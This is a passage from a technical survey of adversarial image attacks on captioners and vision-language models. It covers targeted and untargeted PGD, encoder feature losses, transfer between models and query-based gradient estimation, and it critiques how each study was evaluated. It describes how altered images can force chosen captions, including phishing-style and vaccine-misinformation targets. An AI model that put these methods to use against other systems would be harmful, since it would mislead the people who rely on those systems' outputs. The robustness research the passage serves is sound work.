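With a budget of 1/255, the COCO score drops by 89%. With 4/255 it falls below 3.01, the average for human captions shuffled among the images. It can fall that low because the shuffled captions are still ordinary COCO sentences that share common phrases with the references, while many of the captions at 4/255 are not ordinary sentences. One reads "Armadillo is riding armadillo", and another keeps repeating "spider web". At 1/255 the captions are mostly fluent descriptions of something else, so the last few points of the drop partly reflect a change in style.

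The attack also worked when Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the pixel changes and undid the rest, lowering the COCO score to 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255. Giving the model four captioned example images barely protected it, as the scores were 11.30 and 2.14 when the attacker could alter only the image to be captioned.

The targeted attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Target and budget | No examples | Four clean examples | Four examples, also attacked |
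|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password", 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
| The same, 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| The same, 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Attacking the example images as well gives the attacker five images to alter instead of one, which helps most when the budget is small.

The longer sentence has eight words and the shorter one has four. If every word were equally hard to force and the words were independent, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it from 51.7% to about 27%. The actual rate was 4%, so length alone doesn't explain the difference, at least in this simple model. Some of the words may be harder to force when the photograph shows an unrelated scene, or 500 iterations may be too few for eight words. Schlarmann and Hein found that the attack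 on the longer sentence improved at the smaller budget when they ran 5,000 iterations, which supports the second explanation.

### Spoiling a caption is cheap, dictating one is expensive

To measure the effect of the iteration count, Schlarmann and Hein repeated both attacks on 100 COCO images at 1/255:

| APGD iterations | CIDEr after the untargeted attack | Success of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
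| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Ten iterations of PGD cut the CIDEr score to less than half its value on clean images but never produced the target sentence. An untargeted attack succeeds with almost any sentence that doesn't correctly describe the image, and often one wrong word near the start is enough.

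A targeted attack has to produce a single image that makes every token of the target sentence the top choice at its position. A pixel change that helps one token may hurt another, so the attack has to find a compromise among them. After ten iterations the target may already be much more likely than before, but the success rate stays at zero until every token is the top choice. The success rate was still rising after 1,000 iterations, and the next 4,000 added 14 percentage points.

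A robustness test that runs few iterations can therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness. At ten iterations, this model would have looked immune to targeted attacks, although attacks with 5,000 iterations control its output for most images. The number of iterations matters less for untargeted attacks, but the CIDEr score after ten iterations is still five times as high as after 5,000.

Researchers also have less computing power available per image than many attackers. A test with 500 iterations on 1,000 images takes half a million forward and backward passes for each setting, and Schlarmann and Hein report that this was the most their computing resources allowed. Someone who wants to spread a single manipulated picture can easily run ten times as many iterations on it. Success rates measured on large sets of images are therefore more likely to understate the risk than to overstate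 it.

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They measured the accuracy of short answers to 500 questions about images, not captions. LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 80.6% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and to 76.8% at 16/255. Llama 3.2 Vision started at 42.8% and lost at most about 10 percentage points at any budget. Fox and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than LLaVA in relative terms.

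The results at very large budgets make this hard to believe. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Lenient scoring and guesses that don't depend on the picture may explain some of those correct answers, but an effective attack would steer the model towards wrong ones. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. Any perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 128/255, so the best attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. The search must have missed much better perturbations. It ran for only 5 iterations at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

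Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for this dataset. Fox and colleagues suspect that the prompt format or other details of their set-up caused the gap. A model that already gets most questions wrong has less accuracy to lose, so the small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

A stronger attack on a smaller version of LLaVA gave a very different result. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran 100 iterations of APGD on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the same question dataset, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 28.4% at 4/255. They also measured captions, on 500 images from each dataset:

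| Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO CIDEr | Flickr30k CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.30 | 79.37 |
| APGD, 4/255 | 12.86 | 6.29 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 6.34 | 3.77 |
| Stronger combined attack, 8/255 | 1.63 | 0.54 |

The combined attack uses several of the human captions as references instead of one. If the new caption still scores too well, it attacks the image again with more precise arithmetic. A competent attack with 100 iterations had lowered the COCO score to 6.34 and accuracy on the questions to 26.3%. At the same budget, the combined attack lowered them to 1.63 and zero.

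Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 10,000 iterations on 25 COCO images, with three target captions per image. Close to 100% of the attacks succeeded at both 4/255 and 8/255. The sample is small, but the results follow the same pattern as OpenFlamingo's. An attacker who runs enough iterations can nearly always dictate the caption.

### The Qwen models

PGD has succeeded much less often in tests on more recent models. Zhang and colleagues used it to attack Qwen3-VL-8B on 469 pairs of images. They asked the model about the main object in the first image and tried to make it answer with a single word, such as "dog", that named the main object in the second. They counted a success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original one was there. PGD succeeded on about 24% of the pairs at 4/255, and on about the same share at 16/255.

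A different white-box attack on the same pairs reached 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255, so this plateau is not a limit on what pixel changes can do to Qwen3-VL. That attack makes the model's internal representation of the image resemble that of the second image, instead of optimising an answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models appear robust at small budgets because the attacks are weak.

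The early stopping in their PGD may contribute to the plateau. A run that stops within eight steps never gets beyond 4/255, so it would produce the same altered image with a budget of 16/255. The loss also has no term for removing the original object. At 4/255, a further 44.3% of the pairs ended in a mixture, where the model confirmed the new object but still reported the old one or named something else as the main object.

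Arokiaraj and colleagues obtained the weakest result. Even at 16/255, their attack on Qwen2.5-VL never produced the exact caption "A coconut.", and they report that the word "coconut" appeared in the captions of only 38 of 200 images. The attack seems to have been faulty. On average it made "A", the first token of the target, less likely by 0.25 to 0.33, whereas a working targeted attack should make it more likely. Each step was also a quarter of the whole budget, which left little room for fine adjustment. The model itself is vulnerable, since Zhang and colleagues' representation attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 66.1% of pairs at only 8/255.

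### Are newer models harder to attack?

The targeted results don't form a fair comparison between old and new models, because almost everything else changed too:

| Model | What the attacker needed | Budget | Iterations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | A four-word sentence in the caption | 4/255 | 500 | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | One of three target captions | 4/255 | 10,000 | Close to 100% |
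| Qwen3-VL-8B | A one-word answer and two consistent replies | 4/255 | Up to 500 | About 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The exact caption "A coconut." | 16/255 | 500 + 500 | 0% |

The newer tests often require the attack to do more than produce one fixed output. Zhang and colleagues optimised their image for one question and then asked others, while Schlarmann and Hein used the same prompt for the attack and the test. *Attention Hijacking* also aims for an image that triggers the same response to many different questions. An image can pass the older test and fail the newer ones, so a lower success rate may simply reflect a harder task. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier attack made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time with a budget of 4/255, but could not make it consistently assert a false fact with the same budget.

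Researchers have also changed how they judge success. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) describes a white-box attack that controls either the whole output or chosen parts of it, including the token that ends the text. GPT-4o decides whether the output meets each task's criterion. Others have changed the limit on the perturbation. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports 94–96% success at producing arbitrary captions on transformer-based captioners by altering only 7 of 577 image patches. The same alteration works on different images. The limit applies to the number of patches, so the success rate isn't comparable with results at a small ε.

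Zhang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They ran their representation attack on two generations of Qwen with the same image pairs and success criteria. At 4/255, it succeeded on 33.0% of pairs with Qwen2.5-VL and 38.2% with the newer Qwen3-VL. At 8/255, the figures were 66.1% and 64.4%, so the newer model was not consistently harder to attack. Size may not help much either, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier PGD study in which neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made vision-language models more robust.

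The models in these tests, however, have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight systems now have hundreds of billions. The attack works the same way on a larger model, but each iteration takes more compute, so researchers are even more tempted to stop after a few.

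## Is it enough to attack the image encoder?

An attacker who only wants to spoil a caption can usually do so by attacking the encoder alone. PGD then follows the gradient of a feature loss, which depends only on the encoder's output vectors, not on the decoder. Steering the caption towards a chosen subject is harder this way, and dictating its exact words is mostly infeasible.

### Pushing features away or pulling them closer

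Write f(x) for the encoder's output on image x. The attacker can push this output away from that of the clean image, or pull it towards that of another picture x′. Each goal has two common formulas, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε as before:

- away from the clean image: minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), or maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²
- towards another image: maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x′)), or minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x′)‖²

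The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When the encoder outputs many vectors, the attack averages over them.

Squared distance and cosine similarity can rank the same two changes differently. Suppose the clean feature vector is (3, 4). Moving it to (6, 8) gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine at 1, because only the length has changed. Moving it to (5, 0) gives a smaller squared distance, 20, but lowers the cosine to 0.6.

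The PGD steps stay the same, but an attack that pushes the image's features away from their original values can't start from the clean image. The distance there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and the image never changes. Adding random noise to the starting image solves this, and even a tiny amount is enough. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, add noise of about one millionth of the pixel range.

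### What the attacker saves

The caption loss requires the decoder's weights, a sentence to make more or less likely, and a prompt if the model takes one. A feature loss requires none of these, but it does require a second picture if the attack is targeted.

Leaving out the prompt also makes the altered image work with a wider range of prompts. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked the vision-language model Otter and checked its output by hand. An attack through the whole model spoiled 81.2% of the short captions, but only 17.4% of the replies to requests for more detail, such as "Please provide a detailed description of the image". Their encoder attack, VT-Attack, spoiled 91.4% of the short captions and 82.8% of the detailed replies.

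The encoder is also much smaller than the language model. It has 670 million of the 3.7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 125 million of the 7.8 billion in FastVLM-7B. On a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, Zini and colleagues found that attacking the whole model used 44–47% of the memory, while attacking only the encoder used 13–16%. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder attack took about 100 seconds, while the attack on the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

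### Changing the label is not enough

Early evidence suggested that an attack on the encoder would not carry over to captions. Chen and colleagues attacked only Inception-v3, the CNN in Show and Tell, on 800 ImageNet photographs, trying to make it output a randomly chosen label. They used I-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that raises the target label's score above all others by a set margin. Both attacks produced the target label on every image.

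The researchers then gave the same images to Show and Tell. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or from up to five levels of broader categories, so "food" would count for the target "broccoli". Even by this lenient test, I-FGSM succeeded on only 34.5% of captions and Carlini-Wagner on 22.4%. Show-and-Fool, which uses the whole model, had produced the exact target caption 95.8% of the time, with perturbations about one-seventh as large as I-FGSM's.

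The decoder works from the encoder's features, not the label, and little about those features can be inferred from the label. A classifier computes one weighted sum of the features for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. A label attack only has to push one sum above the others, and many different feature vectors do that, including some that still mostly describe the original picture. Carlini-Wagner may have done worse because its smaller perturbations left the features closer to the originals.

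Fine-tuning may have contributed too. Chen and colleagues mention that training had changed the CNN weights in their captioners, so if they ran the label attacks on the public classifier, the images also had to work on a slightly different network.

### Matching hidden features

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the hidden layer that feeds the decoder instead. They minimised the squared distance between the layer's outputs for the altered image and a target image. They counted an attack as successful if Show and Tell gave both images exactly the same caption.

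This happened for 64.1% of images at the largest budget and 31.9% at the smallest. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, so these budgets correspond to about 38/255 and 6/255. They give 66.7% when comparing their results with those of Chen and colleagues, but that figure matches their result for Show, Attend and Tell. With either figure, the hidden-feature attack did far better than the label attacks on a much stricter test, although the two groups used different photographs.

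Aafaq and colleagues also report 90.1% under a looser criterion, a score above 0.15 on METEOR, which compares words and accepts synonyms. That threshold is very low. Captions from before and after a strong attack should have little in common, but Chen and colleagues found that they still scored 0.110 on average.

The attack worked about equally well on the two captioners, whereas Xu and colleagues' caption-loss attack had worked far better on Show, Attend and Tell than on Show and Tell. Aafaq and colleagues think the earlier attack lost strength on Show and Tell as its gradient passed through the RNN, a step their own attack avoids.

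However, they generate the perturbation with a separate network instead of PGD, and train that network for 300 passes through the training images. The network receives a fixed random pattern rather than the photograph, so it can't tailor the perturbation to each image as PGD does.

Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, brought the idea back to PGD. They attacked ViT-GPT2, which joins a vision transformer to the language model GPT-2. They used the cosine formulas for both goals and added a small penalty on the overall length of the perturbation. They replaced the sign step with the Adam optimiser, which sets each pixel's step from running averages of its past gradients.

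Lapid and Sipper tested 1,000 Flickr30k photographs and used CLIP to measure how well the captions fitted the images. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the untargeted attack lowered the average score from 0.273 to 0.166. The targeted attack lowered it from 0.261 to 0.161, but this only shows that the captions no longer fitted the original images. They write that the model often produced the exact caption of the target picture, but they don't give a rate.

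Larger budgets didn't reliably lower the scores further. Lapid and Sipper suggest that visible distortions make the model more cautious. A simpler explanation is that the search used the larger budgets poorly, as in Fox and colleagues' tests. The scores before the attack also range from 0.273 to 0.364 across the untargeted tests, so the budgets are hard to compare.

### Which vectors to attack

A CLIP encoder outputs two kinds of vectors, called tokens. One class token summarises the whole image, and each patch token represents one small square of it. The ViT-L/14 version produces 256 patch tokens for a 224 by 224 pixel image. LLaVA passes the patch tokens to its language model.

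VT-Attack combines three losses:

- The feature loss pushes each patch token away from its clean value.
- The relation loss groups similar patch tokens of the clean image into clusters, and pushes each token away from the centre of its cluster.
- The semantics loss pushes the class token away from CLIP's encoding of a correct caption, so it also needs that caption and CLIP's text encoder.

The feature loss, the simplest of the three losses, produces most of the effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA's captions, with 1,000 PGD iterations at 8/255, the CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) fell from 31.94 to 20.83 with the feature loss alone and to 20.33 with all three losses.

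*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single loss, which minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch tokens and ignores the class token. With 100 PGD iterations on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 10.8 at 2/255 and to 7.1 at 4/255. BLEU-4, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 33.0 to 4.4.

A follow-up by the same group, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, also pulls the tokens towards the average features of a group of very different pictures, and concentrates on the patches to which the encoder pays most attention. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

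| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| VT-Attack, 150 iterations | 66.8 | 29.5 |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 iterations | 50.8 | 12.2 |
| Cosine loss, class token only | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| Cosine loss, class and patch tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| VEAttack (cosine loss, patch tokens only) | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| VEAttack with Euclidean distance instead | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| PA-Attack, 150 iterations | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The choice of loss formula matters as much as the choice of tokens. Mei and colleagues suggest that a distance loss can concentrate the change in a few dimensions to which the rest of the model may be insensitive, while a cosine loss changes the overall direction. VT-Attack uses a distance or a related measure for its patch tokens, which may explain much of its disadvantage against VEAttack. But VT-Attack did better on short answers to questions from the VQAv2 dataset, where it lowered accuracy to 21.4%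 at 4/255 with 1,000 iterations, while VEAttack lowered it only to 38.4%.

Results on captioners with other encoders are less clear. *VEAttack* reports two CIDEr scores for MiniGPT-4 after its attack, 13.7 in the text and 10.0 in the table. The text also says that VEAttack did best, but in the table an attack on the class token lowered the score further, to 5.4.

Mei and colleagues also support the choice of patch tokens with a proof that an attack through the class token moves the patch tokens at most about 3/√n times as far as a direct attack, where n is the number of patches. For 256 patches, the limit is about 19%. The proof assumes that every patch receives nearly equal attention and that a certain weight matrix has a norm close to 1. But they measured a norm of 1.23, which raises the limit to about 25%, and PA-Attack relies on attention being unequal. The scores in the table are therefore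 better evidence than the proof.

A second proof covers the case where the connector between the encoder and the language model is a single matrix. Such a connector multiplies the length of any change in the features by at least the matrix's smallest singular value. Mei and colleagues measured this value as 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of length 1 would still be at least 0.597 long at the language model's input. The connector therefore can't remove the change, but the proof doesn't show that the decoder will write a wrong caption.

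### Does the decoder's gradient help?

To find out, Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with attacks on the whole of LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The times are for all the COCO test images, and those for the attacks on the whole model are extrapolations from a smaller set:

| Attack | CIDEr on COCO | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the caption loss | 13.1 | 25.5 |
| Combination of caption-loss attacks | 3.1 | 41.9 |
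| VT-Attack, 1,000 iterations | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| VEAttack, 100 iterations | 7.1 | 8.5 |

VEAttack did more damage than APGD in a third of the time, with access to less of the model. An attacker with the whole model could also use a feature loss, so the best possible attack with full access is at least as strong. APGD did less damage here because its caption loss only makes one human caption unlikely, while a feature loss disrupts the information that every correct caption depends on.

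Mei and colleagues also added the language model's internal states to VEAttack's loss. This took nearly four times as long and left the COCO score almost unchanged, at 7.3 instead of 7.1. On Flickr30k it lowered the score from 6.3 to 5.4.

### One public encoder, many captioners

Many captioners share a public encoder. An attacker who knows which encoder a captioner uses can prepare the image without querying the captioner, even if its decoder is secret, and one altered image can work on several captioners. Wang and colleagues crafted images on OpenAI's CLIP encoder and tested them on four models that contain it: LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo. The CLIP scores of the models' captions fell from 30.9–32.0 to 16.8–20.3. Images crafted on another public encoder, EVA-CLIP, had a similar effect on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

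The attack can also work on a model running on someone else's servers. Lapid and Sipper submitted their images to the copy of ViT-GPT2 hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without knowing how the company had set up the model. They got the same false captions as on their own machine.

Access to the encoder alone is less realistic when the developer has trained it further, as most developers of current vision-language models do, because the attacker then needs the new weights. Open models include those weights, but they also include the decoder, so the main reason to use a feature loss on them is that it takes less computation.

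### Steering the caption towards another picture

On newer open models, spoiling a caption through the encoder remains easy, but replacing its subject does not. Zini and colleagues ran 50 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired at random with a target picture. A language model compared the resulting one-sentence captions:

| Captioner | Spoiled, 13/255 | Matched the target picture, 13/255 | Matched the target picture, 51/255 |
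|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Features can move away from the original in many ways, but a targeted attack has to bring them close to one particular set of values. Still, these rates probably understate what targeted attacks can achieve. Fifty iterations are few for a targeted attack, and the rate for Phi-3.5-Vision did not rise even with four times the budget. Zhang and colleagues' attack on the image representation of Qwen2.5-VL reached 66.1% at only 8/255, though with different pictures and a different test of success.

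Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that the decoder determines whether the attack succeeds. In their attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they estimated how highly the model ranked the word "coconut" at successive stages. At the connector's output, the word ranked higher than it did for the clean image, both for images they count as successfully attacked and for those they call resistant. At the decoder's last layer, it still ranked higher than for the clean image when the attack succeeded, but it ranked lower for the resistant images.

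The encoder mattered more than this suggests. Arokiaraj and colleagues call an image resistant if the encoder-only stage of the attack failed to bring the loss below 0.5. Of the 47 images on which that stage succeeded, 38 ended up with "coconut" in the caption. The rankings are also only correlations, and they come from one model, one target and an attack that seems to have been faulty.

### When the attacker still needs the caption loss

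With a feature loss, the attacker can choose the target picture but not the wording of the caption. Even Aafaq and colleagues' exact matches only reproduced the caption that the captioner already gave the target picture. That is enough to get a tank captioned as an ambulance, as Zini and colleagues did with Granite-Vision. It is of little use for producing a sentence like "Please reset your password", because no ordinary photograph leads a captioner to write that. The attacker needs gradients from the decoder to produce such a sentence or to control where particular words appear.

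Researchers who measure robustness also need attacks that use the caption loss. On COCO, VEAttack left a CIDEr score of 7.1, while a combination of caption-loss attacks reduced it to 3.1. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, accuracy was 10.1% after VEAttack and zero after the combined attack. A captioner that withstands an attack on its encoder's features may therefore still fail when the attacker has access to the whole model.

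## Do PGD images also fool captioners the attacker has not seen?

PGD images sometimes fool captioners the attacker has not seen, mostly when the surrogate and the victim are closely related. A PGD image often makes the victim's caption wrong if the victim uses the surrogate's encoder or an encoder fine-tuned from the same weights. An attacker can rarely make an unseen captioner produce a chosen sentence without also being able to query it. The attacks in this section do not use the random resizing and padding that DI-PGD adds.

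### Overfitting to the surrogate

Transfer depends on whether a step that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the victim's. Write gˢ and gᵛ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image. One small untargeted PGD step changes the victim's loss by about

α · Σᵢ sign(gˢᵢ) · gᵛᵢ

where the sum runs over all pixel values. Values at which the two gradients have the same sign raise the victim's loss, and the others lower it. Suppose the victim's gradient is equally large everywhere and the signs agree at 55% of the values. The step then achieves 55% − 45% = 10% of what it would with the victim's own gradient. With 50% agreement it achieves nothing.

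Networks trained on similar photographs probably respond to some of the same patterns, so their gradients partly agree. But each gradient also reflects details of one network's architecture and training, and PGD follows both. Over many steps, it overfits the image to the surrogate, the network used for the optimisation, so the loss keeps improving on that network but not on others. On classifiers, Xie and colleagues found that I-FGSM transferred less well than single-step FGSM, although it was much stronger on the surrogate.

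In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the part of a perturbation that comes from the surrogate. Using a CLIP model as the surrogate, they optimised perturbations starting from a photograph, random noise, and the average of all images in the dataset, then added each perturbation to the photograph. The perturbations made without the photograph still worked on the surrogate, so they must have relied largely on how CLIP responds to pixel patterns in general. They lost more of their effect than the perturbations made from the photograph on ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models built differently from CLIP, but transferred better to another CLIP model. The gradients of the surrogate and victim models agreed more closely where transfer was better.

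These tests measured retrieval, in which a model matches images with texts, rather than captioning. A caption loss gives the attack more to overfit to, because the gradient also passes through the surrogate's decoder.

### From Show and Tell to Show, Attend and Tell

Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks on Show and Tell transfer to Show, Attend and Tell. They altered 1,000 photographs to fool the first model, kept those that it gave the exact target caption, and ran the second model on them. The second model's caption only had to be similar to the target.

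They varied two settings of their Show-and-Fool attack: the weight c on the attack loss, and the margin κ by which each target word has to win. A larger margin makes the attack continue after the surrogate already produces the target caption. These are some of the results on Show, Attend and Tell:

| Margin κ | Weight c | Average length of perturbation | BLEU-4 with its clean caption | BLEU-4 with the target caption |
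|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.203 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.068 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 100 | 21.7 | 0.094 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.066 | 0.245 |

The two models' captions for clean images agree with a score of 0.352, so that is the practical ceiling for transfer. The highest score in the table, 0.245, is 70% of that ceiling, but unrelated captions also score above zero. If they score about 0.066, the lowest agreement between clean and attacked captions, the attack gets 63% of the way from no transfer to full transfer. The same calculation with METEOR gives 64%.

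Going from κ = 5 to κ = 10 doubled the length of the perturbation but raised the target score only from 0.240 to 0.245. The second and fourth rows have almost the same target score, although the perturbation in the fourth is nearly five times as long. Much less distortion was enough to spoil the caption. At a length of 4.5, or just over one pixel level per value on average, the new caption already had little in common with the clean one.

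Chen and colleagues call these images highly transferable and conclude that neither the attention mechanism nor the choice of CNN and RNN matters much for robustness. Their main experiment can't support the claim about the CNN, because both captioners used Inception-v3. Both also learned captioning from the same COCO data. The encoders were not identical, since fine-tuning had changed the two copies of the CNN and Show, Attend and Tell reads its features from an earlier layer. But the attacker's encoder was still closely related to the victim's, which makes the experiment nearer to a gray-box attack than a black-box one.

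Chen and colleagues report a much weaker result for a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, which has a different CNN. Even with an average perturbation length of 38, BLEU-4 between its captions before and after the attack was 0.440, higher than the agreement between the other two captioners on clean images. This average may combine many unchanged captions with others that changed completely, so the attack probably fooled NeuralTalk2 on some images. Chen and colleagues give no score for this model against the target captions.

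### From CLIP to larger captioners

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, attempted something harder. They chose a random COCO caption as the target for each ImageNet photograph and tried to make models such as BLIP-2, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 describe the photograph that way. Their surrogates were public models such as CLIP and BLIP. Write f for the surrogate's image encoder, g for its text encoder and T for the target caption. They compared two feature losses:

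- image-to-text: maximise f(x + δ) · g(T), which brings the image's features close to those of the target caption
- image-to-image: maximise f(x + δ) · f(h(T)), where h is an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which draws a picture of the target caption.

Both attacks used 100 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Zhao and colleagues then asked each victim "what is the content of this image?" and used five CLIP text encoders to compare the answer with the target caption. The table shows the average similarity. Its last column adds black-box queries to the image-to-image attack:

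| Victim | Clean image | Image-to-text | Image-to-image | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The first column is the baseline, since a correct description of the clean photograph is unrelated to the target. The image-to-image attack raised the score over this baseline by 0.305 on BLIP but only 0.012 on LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues write that transfer alone already has a high success rate. The scores support this for BLIP and UniDiffuser but not for LLaVA or Img2Prompt. BLIP is also one of their surrogates, and if they used its own encoder to craft the images they tested it on, its result is gray-box.

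The image-to-text loss did worse on every victim, although it did far better on the surrogate. On one CLIP model, clean photographs had a similarity of 0.142 with the target caption and the generated pictures had 0.313. The image-to-image attack reached 0.302 and the image-to-text attack 0.570. When an altered photograph matches a caption much better than a picture generated from it does, the attack is probably exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate, and Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting. The image-to-image loss also imitates the features of real pictures, which a decoder has learned to describe. The image-to-text results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals for all five text encoders, which looks like a copying error, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain for at least one of these victims.

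The attack by Zhao and colleagues failed on LLaVA, while Wang and colleagues succeeded using the encoder that LLaVA contains, and they needed only a wrong caption. Zhao and colleagues needed a caption with a particular meaning, and the CLIP surrogates they list have different weights from LLaVA's encoder. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

### What queries add

An attacker who can submit images to the victim and read its answers can estimate a gradient without the weights. Let s(x) be the similarity between the victim's answer for image x and the target caption, as a public text encoder measures it. Zhao and colleagues start from the transferred image and add N small random changes σuₙ, one at a time. Their estimate of the gradient is

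(1 / Nσ) · Σₙ [ s(x + σuₙ) − s(x) ] · uₙ

A change that brings the answer closer to the target moves the estimate in the direction of that change, and one that takes the answer further away moves it in the opposite direction. A change that leaves the answer the same adds nothing, so the method works only if some changes alter the wording. Zhao and colleagues use 100 changes per estimate and take eight PGD steps, or about 800 queries per image. They keep the total perturbation within 8/255.

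Queries raised the score on every victim, and raised it most where transfer had failed. They account for 95% of the total gain on Img2Prompt and 92% on LLaVA, but only about half on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. In one example, the target text was about a sketch of a Porsche, and BLIP-2 described a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as "a pencil drawing of sports car". Zhao and colleagues also tried different ways of splitting a fixed budget between transfer and queries on UniDiffuser, and a combination worked better than either alone.

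The final scores are therefore higher than an attacker could achieve with a surrogate alone. Someone who posts an altered picture online without knowing which captioner will process it can't learn from that captioner's answers.

### From classifiers and retrieval models to captions

Classifiers take little compute to use as surrogates, and many are public. Bunzel (2023) crafted PGD images on CNN classifiers and asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 to caption them, in *Transferrability of Adversarial Attacks from Convolutional Neural Networks to ChatGPT4*. Bunzel reported that initial, limited experiments supported the hypothesis that PGD images transfer, and that PGD could disrupt the model's normal functioning. The other attacks had little effect. The later version, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunzel, 2025), covers several variants of GPT-4 and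 describes the PGD images more cautiously as "partly transferable".

This is evidence that an attacker without their own vision-language model can sometimes disturb a commercial captioner, but not that they can control the caption. Chen and colleagues' label attacks had already shown that labels and captions are only loosely connected. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) reports an earlier negative result and shows altered images that a captioner gave exactly the same captions as the originals.

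An image classification result also suggests partial transfer to GPT-4. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was unusually hard to fool. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 altered images (44%) correctly. The other 56% don't all count as transfer, because some images may no longer contain enough information to identify the object, and the prompt also affects GPT-4's accuracy. In a preliminary test, warning GPT-4 that some images might be altered improved its accuracy by about 5%.

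Image-text retrieval models are more similar to captioners, but a difference in task still weakens transfer. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. The researchers created the patterns to attack retrieval on CLIP and ALBEF with Flickr30k images, then tested them on BLIP's captions for COCO images. Every method they tried lost much of its effect. The model, task and dataset all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which matters most.

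### The same captioner with a different prompt

An attacker may not know what prompt a vision-language model will receive with the image. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu et al., 2024) calls an image transferable across prompts if it fools one model whatever the user asks. This differs from transfer across models because the attacker still has all the target model's weights.

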